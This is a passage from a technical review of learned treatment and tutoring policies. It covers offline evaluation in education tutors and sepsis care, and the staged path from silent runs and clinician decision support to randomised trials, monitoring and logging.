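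With so many questions, picking the help that looked best for each one was still prone to error. The team cared about performance over a whole practice session, but that measure was so noisy that choosing by it often failed on new students. Choosing by whether the student's second attempt was correct worked better on average, even for the whole-session result. The final algorithm therefore uses second attempts unless a significance test finds that another choice does better on a combined score, which gives 40% of the weight to the second attempt and 60% to the student's ability estimate for the session. The resulting policy did better than random help in the live test of 166,000 sessions. However, the offline data included only sessions with at least five questions, which could have hidden some of the harm from help that made students give up sooner.

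The team used the same data, with 7,458 pieces of help for 1,753 questions, to test whether some students did better with different help from the best single choice for everyone. Effects did vary between students for some questions, but often too little for a personalised policy to beat a good uniform one. If a hint helps weak students a lot and strong students a little, everyone should get the hint. Personalising helps only when the best choice differs between people, as FPS's results for groups 3 and 4 suggest.

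The two findings can both be true, since CK-12 personalised one hint at a time while FPS chose a policy for 12 problems. But FPS's advantage over existing methods depends on 13 students, whereas CK-12 had at least 100 for each piece of help it tested.

Long sequences of decisions have produced fewer clear successes. The policy that Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill chose for their fractions tutor did no better than the baseline in a test with 220 students, and the spring 2026 test of the probability tutor that Islam reports was too small to distinguish its policies. Refraction had six decisions per player and CK-12 made one decision at a time, and both had random logs from thousands of people. Offline estimates are most reliable under these conditions.

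### Learned treatment policies in medicine

The best-known learned treatment policy is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski, Leo Celi and colleagues published in 2018. As Zhao describes, it learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. It grew out of work that only forecast treatment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes an early model by Celi and colleagues that predicted patients' fluid needs on the second day of intensive care with 77.8% accuracy.

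One of the main results supporting it was that mortality in records from other hospitals was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it would have chosen. HOPE's hospital test relied on a similar measure of agreement, which can favour a policy of never treating anyone because untreated patients tend to be less ill.

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues found that learned sepsis policies may undertreat the sickest patients, one of the main criticisms of this line of work. Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, who had worked on the AI Clinician, then wrote guidelines for the field with Gottesman and others, published in 2019. According to Zhao, under the guidelines researchers should give clinical reasons for their choice of states, actions, time steps and outcomes before they compare algorithms.

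Newer policies still rely mostly on records. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) learned a tube-feeding policy from more than 11,000 intensive-care patients. It sets calories, protein and water every four hours. They estimated mortality of 18.8% under the policy, compared with 22.8% under the clinicians. They calculated the 18.8% by linking estimated values to death rates in the records, so any error in the estimated values affects the mortality estimate.

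They also found that patients whose feeding departed further from the policy died more often, while departures from a random policy were not linked to mortality. A random policy is an easy comparison, because agreement with it is unrelated to the patient's condition. A policy that copied typical feeding would be a stricter comparison. Very sick patients often can't tolerate typical feeding, so departures from it would probably also be associated with higher mortality.

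*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) develops a daily steroid-dosing policy on one American database and validates it on another, which covers many hospitals. Testing a policy on a second database can show that it depends on one hospital's habits. But if doctors everywhere give steroids to patients who look sicker than their charts indicate, both databases have the same bias.

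Tests on people are much rarer. In his 2026 review, Zhao calls healthcare research rich in policies but poor in evidence about interventions. The studies that have tested policies on people mostly involve actions with mild or quickly reversible effects. For example, four Parkinson's patients each tried six brain-stimulation policies. Zhao also cites an anaesthesia controller tested on human volunteers, and apps such as HeartSteps, which randomise activity suggestions many times per person. The app trials give strong evidence on what people do in the next hour, but much less on their health years later.

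### From an estimate to routine use

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy in six steps: a sensible formulation of the problem, a log that can support the comparison, an estimate of the policy's value, stress tests of that estimate, a prospective study, and monitoring after launch. A policy with a good estimate can go through several cheaper tests before a full trial and routine use.

**Expert screening.** Only three learned policies reached the probability students, and university departments and independent instructors checked them first. A clinician who reads a list of recommendations can notice a dose that is dangerous with a drug the database doesn't include, or a plan that nurses couldn't carry out. Experts are less reliable at predicting which of two reasonable policies is better, as Refraction's designers found. The classroom tests of HOPE and FPS compared only policies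 that experts had accepted, so they give no evidence that the methods would detect a dangerous one.

Zhao advises keeping firm clinical exclusions out of the reward. If a forbidden drug carries a 10-point penalty, a learner may still prescribe it whenever the estimated gain is 11 points. Removing the drug from the list of available actions makes that impossible.

In a silent run, the software computes recommendations for current patients, but nobody sees them. This shows whether the inputs are available when staff make the decision. In a log, the 16:00 record may include the result of a blood sample taken at 15:30, even though the laboratory didn't send that result until 17:10. A silent run also shows how often the policy disagrees with the staff, and for which patients. If it disagrees in 2% of cases, a trial will need very many patients to detect any effect. Researchers can also freeze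 the policy and evaluate it again on the new records, which didn't exist when they made their choices. Because treatment doesn't change, a silent run can't measure the effect of following the recommendations.

**Limited decision support.** Next, a few clinicians see the advice and remain free to ignore it. Zhao points out that the policy under test is then a joint one, made up of the software and the people who respond to its recommendations. In symbols, if the software recommends $r$ with probability $\pi(r\mid h)$ and a clinician who also knows $u$ responds with treatment $a$ with probability $c(a\mid r,h,u)$, patients receive

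$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(a\mid h,u) = \sum_r \pi(r\mid h)\,c(a\mid r,h,u)$$

Whether the software helps can depend on $c$, but records from before the software existed contain no information about $c$. Suppose there are 100 patients for whom the advice differs from what the doctor would have done. Following it would raise the chance of survival by 5 percentage points for 80 of them and lower it by 20 points for the other 20, so the average effect is zero. When the doctors accept half of the good advice, average survival rises by 2 points if they reject all of the harmful advice and falls by 2 points if they accept all of it. Clinicians may dismiss good advice if they see too many alerts, or stop checking the advice if they trust the software too much.

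Overrides also give information about hidden states. When doctors repeatedly reject a low dose because a patient "looks grey", they are describing a confounder that the database lacks. Zhao suggests that software should defer to a human, collect more information or offer fewer options when its estimates are uncertain. Such a policy may do more good than one that always makes a recommendation.

A trial that assigns patients to the software at random removes the confounding that no calculation on the log could rule out. The comparison has to include everyone in the software group, whether or not their doctors followed the advice, because the patients whose doctors followed it may be healthier. Doctors who learn from the advice may start treating the control patients differently. Assigning whole wards instead of individual patients avoids this, but it requires more patients because those on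 the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

DeepEN's estimate gives an idea of the size. To detect a fall in mortality from 22.8% to 18.8% with 80% power at the usual 5% level, a trial needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.228\times 0.772 + 0.188\times 0.812\right]}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}600$$

patients per group. If clinicians follow the advice only half the time, at random, the expected fall shrinks to 2 points and the trial needs about 6,700 per group. Measuring acceptance during limited decision support is therefore essential for planning the trial. Where actions are frequent and low in risk, a micro-randomised trial gets far more comparisons from each participant.

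**Monitoring.** A successful trial result applies to the patients, staff and standards of care at the time. Zhao recommends tracking the policy's actions, outcomes overall and by subgroup, overrides, uncertainty and data quality, and reviewing, rolling back or retesting the policy after any major change. Tracking outcomes alone can be slow to reveal a problem. In a hospital with 500 sepsis patients a year and 20% mortality, chance moves the yearly rate by about 1.8 percentage points, so a real rise of 2 points could go unnoticed for years. A jump in overrides or a shift in the recommended doses may appear within days.

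Zhao proposes that every study carry an "evidence card" that shows the highest stage the study has reached and the conditions under which its policy becomes unacceptable. By that standard, the steroid policy has reached external validation, and the AI Clinician's original results go no further. The card would also list the policies that researchers rejected and why, so that other groups don't try them again.

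### What to record for the next evaluation

A deployed policy produces the log for the next one. Much of what makes hospital records hard to use is information that somebody had at the time and didn't store. Software can save it automatically:

| Item to record at each decision | Use in a later evaluation |
|---|---|
| Policy version and the probability of every available action | Exact importance weights, and a coverage check before anyone looks at outcomes |
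| Inputs as the software had them, with their arrival times | Keeps later information out of the state |
| Actions that were unavailable, with the reason | Distinguishes a forbidden action from an unpopular one |
| Recommendation, whether anyone saw it, and the response | Separate estimates for the advice and for the treatment |
| Reason for an override | Turns part of the hidden state into a recorded variable |
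| Treatment delivered, with dose and time | Separates orders from what the patient received |
| Outcome and its date, or the reason it is missing | Correction for people who leave or don't answer |
| Group and candidate policies at arrival | Tests of other selection rules on the same people |

The most valuable addition is to keep some randomness in the tutor's choices. Once a tutor always follows its new policy, the log contains no alternatives, so the next evaluation has no coverage of other policies. Suppose the tutor follows its policy at 90% of decisions and otherwise picks one of the three options at random, so that it takes the preferred option with probability 0.933 and each of the others with probability 0.033. A log of 1,307 students then has an effective sample size of about 23 for evaluating a policy that differs at one of the ten problems, and less than one for a policy that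 differs at two. A little randomness therefore supports testing only small changes to the policy, one at a time.

Designers can get more from the same amount of randomness by concentrating it where the options look equally good, so that students lose little. A hospital could likewise randomise only between doses that the treating doctors consider equally acceptable, with the patients' consent and ethical approval. Severely ill patients would never go untreated under such a scheme, so the log still couldn't be used to evaluate a policy of withholding treatment from them.
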